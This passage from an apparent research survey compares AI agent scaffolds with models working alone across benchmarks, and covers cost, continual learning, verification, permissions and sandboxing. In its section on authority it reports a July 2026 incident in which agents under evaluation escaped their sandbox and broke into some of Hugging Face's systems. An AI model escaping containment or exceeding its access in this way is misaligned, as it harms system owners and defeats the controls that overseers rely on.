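| Model | Malena's medal rate | Lead over Arbor | Lead over AiScientist | Lead over MLEvolve | Lead over ScienceFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 60.0% | 0.0 (−5.6 to 5.6) | 7.8 (0.0 to 15.6) | 10.0 (3.3 to 16.7) | – |
| GLM 5.2 | 62.5% | 16.7 (10.0 to 22.5) | 15.4 (8.7 to 21.9) | 23.3 (17.5 to 28.4) | 38.1 (31.1 to 45.0) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.4% | −5.6 (−13.3 to 2.2) | −1.1 (−10.0 to 7.8) | 17.8 (8.9 to 26.7) | 10.0 (1.1 to 17.8) |
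| Gemma 4 31B | 17.8% | – | −2.2 (−7.8 to 3.3) | −4.4 (−10.0 to 1.1) | – |

On the two strongest models, no specialised scaffold beat the single session. On Gemma, a weaker model, MLEvolve's lead in medals could be chance, but its lead of 10.5 percentile points (6.4 to 14.7) was clear. Gemma therefore still benefited from a scaffold that organised its search.

The DeepSeek results show no significant difference, but Arbor's true lead there could be as large as 13 points. Each task had only three or four 24-hour runs. The intervals also reflect only variation between runs, not how the results might change with other competitions.

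Malena is the researchers' own system, so they may have tuned it more carefully than its rivals. They did fix faults in the other scaffolds and try alternative settings. In one of these tests, on ten tasks with DeepSeek V4 Flash, reducing the model's reasoning length from maximum to medium raised the share of MLEvolve's runs that won medals from zero to 25%, because it had time to produce 63 candidate programs per run instead of 19. The main comparison used the medium setting for this model.

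Results were similar on a second benchmark, NatureBench, where agents try to beat the published result of a recent paper from a *Nature* journal. With Kimi K3, Malena succeeded on 26.7% of 40 tasks, AiScientist on 27.1% and MLEvolve on 11.7%. But MLEvolve used the live scoring service about half as often, which gave it fewer chances to improve its score, because the benchmark counts an agent's best score.

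Brilliantov and colleagues cite related evidence from software engineering. *Don't blame the large language model* (Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) followed 35 releases of coding harnesses and, with the model held fixed, found no statistically significant improvement on SWE-bench.

### What the model does in place of the search code

In the whale task, GLM 5.2 settled within the first 17 of its 80 saved versions on a design in which one part matched a photograph to known whales and another determined whether the whale was new. The other 63 versions refined this design, for example by replacing the image model or raising the resolution. In a sample of ten tasks, Malena tried a broad mix of techniques at first, then concentrated on combining models and choosing between them. MLEvolve's mix hardly changed after the first tenth of a run.

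Brilliantov and colleagues conclude that a capable model can direct much of this search itself. The evidence is indirect, since GLM 5.2 also labelled the techniques. But it comes from a controlled comparison, and it fits Rajasekaran's experience of deleting parts of his harness as Claude improved.

The researchers suspect that the cause is training on long coding tasks, and they support this by comparing versions of DeepSeek V4. The coding environment brought almost no improvement over chat for the preview versions. It clearly helped the final versions, which had comparable base models but much more training as coding agents, though it helped them less than it helped GLM 5.2. The researchers call this evidence suggestive because they compared finished releases and did not run an experiment that changed only the training.

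If they are right, the same training increases the gain from an external resource, because the model learns to use it, much as CompactionRL increased the gain from compaction. It also reduces the gain from code that directs the model, because the model learns to direct itself.

### The 28-point difference on GAIA

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on 139 general-assistant questions. The first was a single agent running a ReAct loop. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that could trigger revisions. The third had the model write a plan and then carry it out from a fresh prompt. Starace registered his predictions in advance, including one that stronger models would depend less on the choice of scaffold.

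The table shows the difference between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points. It excludes runs affected by a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models.

| Model | Easier questions (Level 1) | Harder questions (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

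On the easier questions, the gap shrinks as the Claude models get stronger, as Starace had predicted. Some of this is probably a ceiling effect, because Opus answered 83% of these questions correctly with ReAct. On the harder questions, the pattern disappears. Opus scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater, but this 28-point gap falls to 14 points if the faulty runs count as wrong answers.

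This is weaker evidence against absorption than it looks, because the scaffolds had different tools. ReAct had a web browser that the agent had to operate step by step, while the other two had a web search tool and a text editor. Any comparison with ReAct therefore mixes the effect of the tools with the effect of how the scaffold organised the work.

The two structured scaffolds had identical tools, so comparing them tests the effect of organisation more cleanly. Opus did about equally well with both. Its odds of success were about 3.3 and 3.6 times those with ReAct, in a statistical model covering both levels. The difference in tools could therefore explain much of the 28-point gap, although planning, which both scaffolds included, could also have contributed.

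How the scaffold was organised did matter for some models. Gemini did best when it planned first and then worked alone, scoring 86.0% on the harder questions, compared with 75.2% with the more elaborate scaffold of planner, actor and rater. But planning first gave Haiku its worst result on the easier questions, 22.6%.

Starace also switched off extended reasoning in every model, partly to control costs. Models trained to plan and check their work while reasoning had less chance to do so, which may have left more for a scaffold to add. Brilliantov and colleagues ran nearly all their scaffolds at each model's maximum reasoning effort, so their models could use much more of the abilities they had absorbed.

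Starace also expected planning to help with questions that came with documents, but Gemini and GPT-5.5 already answered all of the harder ones correctly with ReAct, which again left no room for improvement. This is less of a problem in the MLE-bench results, where the best medal rate was 62.5%, though all the systems came close to the maximum on the five easiest competitions. Malena's lead was clearest on a harder group.

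### Accuracy and price

Gundlach and colleagues found that, across 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in performance at a given price than the choice of model did. This sounds like the opposite of what Brilliantov and colleagues concluded.

They began with a regression that predicts accuracy from cost and benchmark alone:

logit(p) = b ln(cost) + (an effect for each benchmark) + error

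This accounted for about 52% of the variation, after an adjustment for the number of variables. Adding an effect for each scaffold improved the fit more than separately adding an effect for each model. In the most extreme cases, moving from a general scaffold to a specialised one gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the price. The paper estimates that AI progress lowers the price of a given level of performance about tenfold each year, so the change of scaffold in these cases was worth roughly two years of progress.

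A scaffold can greatly affect the cost of a run without changing what the model can achieve. With GLM 5.2, Malena's tokens cost an estimated $12.12 per run, compared with $1.95 for AiScientist. Malena sends its whole growing history back to the model at every turn, while AiScientist starts shorter sessions. Renting the graphics processor for 24 hours cost $24 to $85, more than the tokens did. On a task that doesn't need a graphics processor, a sixfold difference in token costs could determine which scaffold to use.

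The hundredfold figure is also relative to one general scaffold, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. Gundlach and colleagues add that some of the specialised scaffolds may be tailored too closely to their benchmarks. Most of the scaffolds were used on only one benchmark, so their effects are hard to separate from the benchmark's difficulty.

The share of variation that scaffolds explain also depends on which systems are in the data. The leaderboard covers frontier models from four developers. If it included much weaker models, the choice of model would probably explain more. The data also cannot show whether scaffolds are becoming less important, because they do not follow scaffolds over time. Gundlach and colleagues expect scaffolds to stay important or become more so, but present this as a personal view.

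Scaffolds can also change which model looks best. Gundlach and colleagues found that the ranking of models changed substantially with the scaffold on most of the benchmarks, but stayed mostly the same on SciCode. Starace cites a study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks, in which scores shifted but the ranking remained stable. A ranking from one scaffold may therefore hold in another, but it is safer to check.

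### Models trained inside their own scaffolds

CORE-Bench Hard tests whether agents can reproduce the findings of scientific papers from the papers' code. In the leaderboard data, Claude models did exceptionally well on it when they ran in Claude Code. Claude Code may be unusually well designed. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the result could also arise because Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust each to suit the other, but they say their data can't establish whether it does.

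*From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), calls this kind of joint development "co-evolution". Co-evolution makes scaffold gain hard to interpret. Suppose a developer trains a model inside scaffold A, and the model then solves 70% of tasks in A and 60% in a generic scaffold B. A may be the better design, or the model may be used to A's tools and instructions. If a second copy, trained in B instead, solves 70% in B and 60% in A, the difference comes from familiarity. Outsiders can't run this test on a commercial model, because they can't retrain it. A familiarity effect is plausible, since Liu and colleagues found that changing only the format of tool calls could sharply reduce success.

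METR, which measures the abilities of AI agents, found no such advantage. In February 2026, it tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex, and compared each with one of METR's own general scaffolds. It measured time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling its results. Claude Code beat METR's simple ReAct loop in 50.7% of these samples, while Codex beat Triframe, the more elaborate of METR's two scaffolds, in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Before each action, Triframe has one model call give advice, several propose actions and several more rate the proposals.

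Token limits probably don't explain the result, because giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its preliminary score. But Claude Code and Codex were designed for a person to check in on the work, and nobody did this in METR's tasks. GPT-5 sometimes ended a run in Codex by offering to make further changes, although there was no user to respond. METR also did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model that might have suited the Codex scaffold better. And early measurements suggested that each model did better in the METR scaffold used for this comparison than in METR's other one, so the baseline was fairly strong.

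More recent data suggest that the strongest models depend less on their own scaffolds. The financial software company Ramp ran coding models in their developers' harnesses and in a generic harness with only a Bash command line. The blog post *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) compared the change in each model's score with its rating on a general index of model ability. The table shows the three models that lost the most in the generic harness and the three that lost the least.

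| Model | Ability index | Own harness | Generic harness | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |

Across all 13 models, those with higher ratings tended to lose less. If ratings and losses were unrelated, a relationship at least this strong would appear by chance about 5% of the time (p = 0.051). The index accounted for about 30% of the variation in the losses (R² = 0.304). None of the scores in the table is near 100%, so a ceiling effect does not explain the best models' small losses.

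This is one blogger's regression on one company's results, and 13 models are too few to settle the question. Ability is also unlikely to explain all of the differences in points lost. Terra and Muse Wonder have almost the same rating, but Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder lost 0.8. Terra and Luna, both from OpenAI, have very different ratings but lost the same amount, perhaps because OpenAI fits its models closely to its own harness.

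## Which scaffold functions have stayed outside the weights, and why?

Even a model that works as well with a plain command line as with its developer's harness still needs the command line. Some scaffold functions have stayed outside every model because developers have not yet found a reliable way to train them into the weights. Others, such as changing a file or limiting what the model may do, only work if something separate from the model performs them.

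Liu (2026), a Stanford mathematician who works with a team that builds agents for proving theorems, makes a similar distinction in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. In Liu's experience, components that make up for a model's weaknesses tend to become unnecessary as models improve, while those that organise the work or manage the context "do not obviously depend on model strength".

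The team's own systems illustrate this. In Danus, from July 2026, a main agent divides a problem among several workers, and a separate verifier judges each statement they claim to have proved. Statements that pass go into a shared graph of facts. In September, the team rebuilt Danus as Pharos for a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra.

| Component | Danus | Pharos |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model that gives advice | GPT-5.5 Pro, every hour or two | Removed |
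| Time a worker spends on each fact | About ten minutes | One to two hours |
| Planning | Periodic summaries | A live record of possible routes |
| Large numerical computations | None | Allowed, within limits |
| Separate verifier | Yes | Yes |
| Shared graph of verified facts | Yes | Yes |

The models and the harness changed together, so this is a history of design choices, not an experiment. Still, the team removed the outside adviser and gave workers bigger jobs, but kept the verifier and gave the stronger model more access to computation.

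### Learning that lasts between sessions

A model with fixed weights keeps nothing from a session unless a harness saves it. Newer models write better notes than older ones, but a note affects the model only when the harness puts it in the context. The note takes up tokens every time, and it contains only what the model could put into words. Updated weights would influence every later answer without the model having to read a note. But they are harder to correct, because a user can delete a wrong line from a file but can't easily find one fact among billions of weights.

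The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages what a model learned earlier. The same weights contribute to many answers, so a change that stores one fact can alter answers on other subjects.

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to prepare its own study material. Their method, SEAL, works like this when the aim is to learn the contents of a passage:

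1. Have the model read the passage and write a "self-edit", which here is a list of the passage's implications.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the passage and the self-edit.
3. Ask the updated copy questions about the passage without showing it the text.
4. Do this for five self-edits per passage, and keep the one that leads to the best answers.
5. Fine-tune the original model to write self-edits like the ones kept, then repeat.

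Zweiger and colleagues tested SEAL on a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, using questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly without the passage in its prompt, after training on one passage or on 200 together.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
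| Passage and implications, before SEAL training | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and implications, after SEAL training | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training the model repeatedly on the passage taught it almost nothing, but training it on restatements of the passage helped considerably. SEAL's training added 7.3 points for a single passage but only 2.8 for 200 passages.

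In a second test, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model chose how to vary the examples in visual puzzles and which settings to use for its own fine-tuning. After SEAL training, 29 of its 40 self-edits (72.5%) led to a correct solution, compared with 20% before. The researchers had selected the eight puzzles in this test because this kind of training could solve them.

When Zweiger and colleagues used SEAL to update a model on one passage after another, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined. *STABLE* (2025) adds a gate that checks each edit for such forgetting before accepting it. SEAL also takes 30 to 45 seconds to test one self-edit, so a round of 250 would take two to three hours if run one at a time. The reward requires questions with known answers for every passage, which are rarely available in everyday work. The model has learned to choose its training material, but outside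 software still does the fine-tuning.

### Writing twenty facts into the weights

A method from January 2026, *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), combines context distillation with on-policy distillation. The teacher has an expert's demonstration in its context, while the student writes the answers and learns from the teacher's probabilities for each token. The teacher's weights φ then follow the student's weights θ:

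φ ← αθ + (1 − α)φ

If α were 0.01, the teacher would move 1% of the way towards the student at each step, which would keep the target fairly stable. The student practises on its own answers, so the training should disturb its other behaviour less than copying someone else's text would. But *iSDFT* (2026) points out that the method pulls the student all the way to the teacher, and so favours new learning as strongly as possible.

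In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested similar forms of distillation alongside ordinary fine-tuning. They invented facts such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C" and wrote 20 of them, one at a time, into a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, starting each update from the weights left by the previous one. They then asked new questions about the first 19 facts, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

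| How each fact was trained | Correct answers about the first 19 facts |
|---|---|
| The same statement repeated in two formats | 1% |
| Distillation on the teacher's answers | 13% |
| Distillation on the student's own answers | 27% or 31%, depending on the loss |
| Fine-tuning on 24 varied examples | 46% |

The student model remembered more when it practised on its own answers than when it copied the teacher's, but varied examples worked better still. How a fact was first taught made little difference to whether the model remembered it. In another experiment, the model's accuracy on an earlier fact was still 44% to 48% after it was taught ten more facts with varied examples, but only 8% to 9% when those ten were taught as repeated statements.

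Some forgotten facts left traces. O'Neill and colleagues found 54 cases in which the model failed every question about a fact after training on repeated statements. In the median case, the log-probability the model gave to a statement of the fact still kept 69% of its original rise. Many of the wrong answers contained content from facts the model learned later. The older facts may therefore have become hard to retrieve rather than disappeared, though O'Neill and colleagues did not show that anyone could recover them.

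Supplying facts as notes in the prompt already worked better than writing them into the weights, and the updates made the model worse at using such notes. Before the updates, it correctly answered 83.3% of questions that required it to use other invented facts supplied in the prompt. After 20 updates with varied examples, it answered 73.9% correctly. Its average score on a small mixed benchmark of mathematics, general knowledge and formatting also fell, from 81.0% to 62.3%.

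The experiment used small models, and most of the facts contradicted what those models had already learned, so it doesn't show how well a large model would learn ordinary new information. O'Neill and colleagues also didn't control the size of the updates, so smaller updates may explain part of the advantage of varied examples.

Researchers are trying other ways to change weights during use. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that updates one matrix in its existing processing blocks as it runs, so it doesn't have to be retrained from scratch. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes methods with a periodic "sleep" phase that transfers recent experience from the context into the weights.

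Even if updating a model's weights caused no forgetting, the benchmark results, security reviews and integration tests done on the old weights would no longer apply. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that losing this certification, rather than the computing time, is the main drawback of updating a model in use. An organisation might therefore keep the weights fixed and store new information in files.

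### Is this the main gap?

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) that written instructions can't replace learning from practice. He compares prompting to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written instructions to the next. No set of instructions, he says, would let a beginner play well. He says human employees become valuable because they notice small mistakes and improve with practice, while a model loses what it learned about a user's preferences when the session ends. He doesn't think summaries solve this, and describes Claude Code reversing an optimisation because the summary had left out the reason for it.

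Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person does, for any white-collar work. In a December 2025 update on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he expected early versions of continual learning within a year but thought the human-level version might take another five to ten years.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that broad training plus learning within the context might be enough for most of AI's economic effects. A million tokens can hold what a person would need days or weeks to read, and a model can read in one session a codebase that a new employee might take six months to learn. He also thought there was a good chance of solving continual learning within one or two years.

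Patel answered that coding is a special case, because the codebase already serves as an external memory and few other jobs have one. Their disagreement therefore depends largely on how much of a job people can put into text. O'Neill and colleagues' results favour Amodei for plain facts, since a sentence in the prompt worked much better than updating the weights. But plain facts are the easiest knowledge to write down, and the experiment doesn't test the taste or habits built up over months that Patel expects notes to lose.

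### Independent checking

A compiler, a test suite and a proof checker can each miss errors, but they don't share the model's mistakes. For example, people can write mathematical proofs in the programming language Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks every step mechanically, so a persuasive but invalid argument doesn't pass.

Asking the same model again is a much weaker check if its errors tend to repeat. Suppose each attempt has a probability e of being wrong, and the errors of two attempts have correlation ρ. The probability that both are wrong is

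e² + ρe(1 − e)

The table uses invented correlations and a model that gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong on its first attempt.

| Correlation between errors | Second attempt also wrong | Second attempt right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 45 |
| 0.9 | 91 | 9 |

If two wrong answers to the same question always match, comparing two attempts exposes 90 of the first attempt's 100 errors when the attempts' errors are independent, but only 9 when their correlation is 0.9. A test suite that misses a tenth of wrong answers, for reasons unrelated to why the model got them wrong, would expose 90 in either case.

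A scaffold can reduce this correlation without changing the weights. In Rethlas, the system from which Danus takes its workers, the verifier starts with an empty context and receives the proof without the reasoning that led to it. Liu compares this to a journal's use of referees, since authors and models both tend to accept their own proofs. A fresh context removes the influence of the earlier reasoning, but not of any false information in the weights.

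The team's OSVerify goes further by dividing up the checking. One agent breaks a proof into pieces and lists possible errors, and another decides whether each error is real. The table shows the percentage of invalid solutions that different methods rejected on three sets of mathematics problems. All the methods used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and could reject at most 5% of valid solutions.

| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
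|---|---|---|---|
| One judgement | 0 | 54.4 | 0 |
| Vote over 16 judgements | 38.4 | 69.2 | 35.9 |
| OSVerify | 70.4 | 84.7 | 58.0 |
| OSVerify with a trained error judge | 89.6 | 83.2 | 62.3 |

OSVerify also beat voting when both used the same number of tokens, so the model could find many errors that repeated general judgements missed. On two of the three sets, reinforcement learning then improved the agent that judged suspected errors. Training can therefore move more of the skill of checking into the weights. But the best version still accepted over a third of the invalid solutions on FirstProof-Eval.

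Using different models doesn't guarantee independent checks either. Liu describes a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, that passed twelve rounds of checks by GPT-6 Astra (running in Codex) and two Claude models, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, then found an error in it. This is a single case reported by OSVerify's own developers, but it shows that twelve clean reviews can be weak evidence.

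A proof checker such as Lean's kernel can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't check that people wrote down the statement they meant. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, with about 230,000 lines of Lean. Critics questioned whether the formal statement matched the mathematical claim in ordinary language.

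Training can't give a model an independent check on itself, because a critic in the same weights shares the model's mistakes. A more accurate model may still make the check unnecessary for easy or unimportant work, as happened with parts of Rajasekaran's evaluator.

### Exact execution and real effects

A model outputs only a sequence of tokens, so something else has to carry out the commands it writes. If a program deletes a file, a model can write out what the program would do, line by line, and may get every line right, but this won't delete the file.

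Exact calculation is different because a model can do it by writing out the steps. Some models had perfect scores on *LLM Mental Math* in June 2026, which suggests that they no longer need a calculator for products of up to nine digits, unless the providers' own tools contributed to those scores.

Cost becomes the main obstacle as numbers get longer. The method taught in schools multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, which takes 81 small multiplications for two nine-digit numbers and a million for two 1,000-digit numbers. Even if the model made a mistake in only one step in a million, its chance of completing the longer calculation without a mistake would be

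(1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 37%

A short line of code gives the exact product almost instantly. Better training could reduce the error rate and a cleverer method could reduce the number of steps, but developers have little reason to pursue either when the model can already write the code. This economic reason for keeping calculation outside the weights gets stronger as the calculations get longer.

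### Authority

Permissions determine which actions the software will carry out. Isolation, often called sandboxing, limits the files and networks a program can reach, and an audit log records what the program did. All three have to work even when the model makes a mistake, so better judgement in the model doesn't replace them.

An agent that wrongly tries to delete a customer's records once in every 10,000 actions would make 100 attempts in a million actions. A model ten times as careful would make 10. Neither would delete any records if the harness works correctly and gives the agent no way to delete them.

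Danus enforces its division of work by limiting what each agent can do. The main agent plans but has no tool for submitting a fact, workers can submit facts but can't approve them, and only the verifier decides which ones enter the graph. If these rules were just written in the prompt, they would hold only as long as each model followed them.

The form of a tool affects how closely the harness can control it. With Bash, a command to read a file and a command to delete one both reach the harness as a string of text. A dedicated tool has named arguments, so the harness can check them, record them or ask the user for approval. Anthropic recommends asking for approval before actions that are hard to reverse. It also suggests that an editing tool check whether a file has changed since Claude last read it, so Claude doesn't overwrite someone else's work.

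Some of this judgement has moved to models. Claude Code has an automatic mode, still experimental in April 2026, in which a second Claude judges whether each Bash command is safe. This can reduce the number of dedicated tools and approval requests. But the second Claude may make the same errors as the first, and Anthropic advises users to use the mode only for tasks whose general direction they trust. The harness still has to block the commands that the second Claude rejects.

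Vaykhansky and Shaket (2026), in *Agent harness engineering*, argue that capabilities move into the model while permissions, sandboxing and policy must stay in the infrastructure. They write for Red Hat, which sells such infrastructure. Their example is a July 2026 incident in which AI agents under evaluation escaped their sandbox and broke into some of Hugging Face's systems. The incident also shows that a boundary outside the model can fail, and that a more capable agent needs a stronger one.

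Most of a harness's code may be infrastructure. Semafor quotes a research paper's estimate that 1.6% of Claude Code's codebase is AI decision logic and the rest is operational infrastructure. Share of code is a poor measure of importance, but if the estimate is right, a model could take over all of the decision logic and leave the harness nearly as large.

### What could still move

Since 2023, part of each of these functions has moved into models. What remains outside differs in whether training could absorb it.

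| Function | What has moved since 2023 | What remains outside | Could training absorb the rest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning between sessions | Choosing what to note and, in experiments, writing study material | Lasting storage and control of weight updates | Possibly, if updates stop causing so much damage |
| Checking | Finding many mistakes | A check with independent errors | No |
| Exact calculation | Many products of up to nine digits | Long calculations | Partly, but code is cheaper |
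| Real effects | Choosing and writing commands | Carrying them out | No |
| Authority | Some judgements about safety | Permissions, isolation and logs | No |

The search index also stays outside the weights. Reliable weight updates could reduce how often a model needs to search, but it would still need a source for new information.

It is harder to say whether context management will stay outside the weights. Liu argues that a task longer than the context window will always need some harness, which is true for any fixed window. But Amodei describes longer windows as an engineering problem, and each increase lets more tasks fit. A later model may therefore not need a harness to divide a week of work into sessions, though it could still need one for a year of work.

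## Does scaffolded performance predict what the next models do alone?

Developers have trained many scaffold functions into models, so a scaffolded system might show today what a later model will do with a plain prompt. That would help forecasters and safety evaluators, who can build a scaffold in weeks but have to wait months for a new model. The idea must be made precise before anyone can test it, because no result could disprove "models will catch up eventually".

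### A prediction with a deadline

Suppose model g, running in scaffold A, scores x on a benchmark at time t. The prediction is that some later model will score at least x on the same benchmark, without A, by time t + L. The forecaster has to fix L in advance, for example at twelve months. The lag is the actual time from t until a later model scores at least x without A.

This version is lenient because any company's model can fulfil it. A stricter one would require the next model from the same developer to do so. The condition "without A" also needs care, since a provider can run its own search behind the API and report the result as the model's score.

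### Thousands of programs for one puzzle

The best-documented cases come from ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid in at most two attempts.

In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write 2,048 programs for each ARC-AGI puzzle, and his scaffold tested every program on the puzzle's example pairs. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that he scored 43%. GPT-4o alone scored 5% on puzzles that ARC Prize keeps off the internet. Even if only one program in a thousand is right, 2,048 attempts have about an 87% chance of producing a right one, and testing on the example pairs rules out most of the wrong ones.

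The next models did not match this score. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 18% in September 2024, and o1 reached at most 32%, according to Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*. In December, a preview of o3 scored 75.7%. The lag was six months, so a forecaster who predicted a match within three months would have been wrong.

But the o3 preview was not simply a model working alone. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that OpenAI had trained it on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles and that the 75.7% came from six samples per puzzle. With 1,024 samples, it scored 87.5%, a gain of about 1.6 points per doubling of the samples, and the cost per puzzle rose from $26 to $4,560. OpenAI released a different version of o3 in April 2025.

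A later result puts the lag at no more than 17 months. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% at about 49 cents per puzzle, beating Greenblatt's score without the six samples that the o3 preview used.

### ARC-AGI-2 and the sixteen-day lag

ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, uses the same format with harder puzzles. Claude Opus 4 had the top score, 8.6%, among the models in ARC Prize's *Which AI Reasoning Model is Best?* Gemini 3 Pro reached 31% in November 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that a scaffold from the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) had described the result by 9 December.

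Poetiq's scaffold has the model write code for each puzzle, runs the code, checks it and fixes errors, then combines several independent runs. Models soon did about as well without a scaffold. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 52.9% at $1.90 per puzzle, about a sixteenth of the price of Poetiq's system.

The next scaffold to lead the benchmark came from an independent researcher. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, describes a system that scored 72.9% at $38.99 per puzzle, using models from three companies. It works like this:

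1. Generate up to 29 candidate answers independently, with some models reasoning in text, some working from images and some writing code. Stop early if the first candidates agree.
2. Put all the candidates' reasoning into one long prompt, and have three judges each read it and choose two answers.
3. Give each judge's first choice two points and second choice one point, then submit the two answers with the most points.

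On the public puzzles, the judges got seven more answers right than a majority vote would have, because they could pick a correct answer even when most candidates were wrong. Land also tried having models refine their answers repeatedly, which had worked for Poetiq, but found that this made the candidates too similar and lowered the score.

Land's paper, dated 3 February 2026, lists 54.0% as Gemini 3 Pro's standalone score. This appears to be Poetiq's scaffolded score, since ARC Prize and Google both report 31% for the model alone. Land's lead of 18.7 points is still right, because the best standalone score was GPT-5.2 Pro's 54.2%. But this kind of mislabelling could easily make the lag between a scaffolded score and a standalone model matching it look shorter than it was.

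The first system from a model provider to beat Land's was an upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think, which scored 84.6% later that month (Google, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*). It probably ran its own search, since the December version used parallel reasoning to explore several hypotheses at once (Doshi, 2025, *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*). The February result is therefore a poor example of a model working alone. It also fits a forecast by Chollet and colleagues that providers would eventually move general refinement scaffolds behind their APIs.

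A cleaner case followed on 19 February. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% without Deep Think (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, 2026), passing Land's score 16 days after the date on his paper. Claude Opus 4.6 came close, at 68.8%.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* attributes the 84.6% to a version from the same generation as Gemini 3.1 Pro, so comparing Google's scores also gives a rough measure of what its own search adds.

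| Generation | Model alone | With Deep Think | Gain in points | Gain on the logit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 (late 2025) | 31.1% | 45.1% | 14.0 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 (February 2026) | 77.1% | 84.6% | 7.5 | 0.49 |

Google's newer model alone scored far above the older one with Deep Think, and it still had room to improve. If the newer model had absorbed the search that Deep Think performs, the gain from adding Deep Think should have fallen towards zero. The gain halved in points but fell much less on the logit scale, so the newer model had not made the search unnecessary. The December score also included code execution, which makes the comparison less exact.

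### Lags on other tasks

The table adds cases from outside ARC-AGI, some from earlier sections. In each row, the later system ran without the scaffold named in the second column.

| Task | Scaffolded system | Score and date | Later system | Score and date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | text-davinci-002, prompted for steps | 40.7%, 2022 | Llama-3.1-8B, problem only | 67.3%, 2024 | Just over two years at most |
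| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o, 2,048 programs | 43%, June 2024 | o3 preview, six samples | 75.7%, December 2024 | 6 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Pro, Poetiq's scaffold | 54%, by 9 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2%, by 3 February 2026 | About 2 months at most |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Three companies' models, Land's scaffold | 72.9%, 3 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1%, 19 February 2026 | 16 days |
| Mathematical olympiad | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Silver standard, 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think variants | Gold standard, 2025 | 12 months, with a different search |
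| Go | AlphaGo Fan with search | 3,144 Elo, 2015 version | AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 Elo, 2017 | Not reached in two years |
| Open-ended computer tasks | AutoGPT | No comparable score, 2023 | Claude Code, itself a scaffold | No comparable score, 2025 | Unknown |

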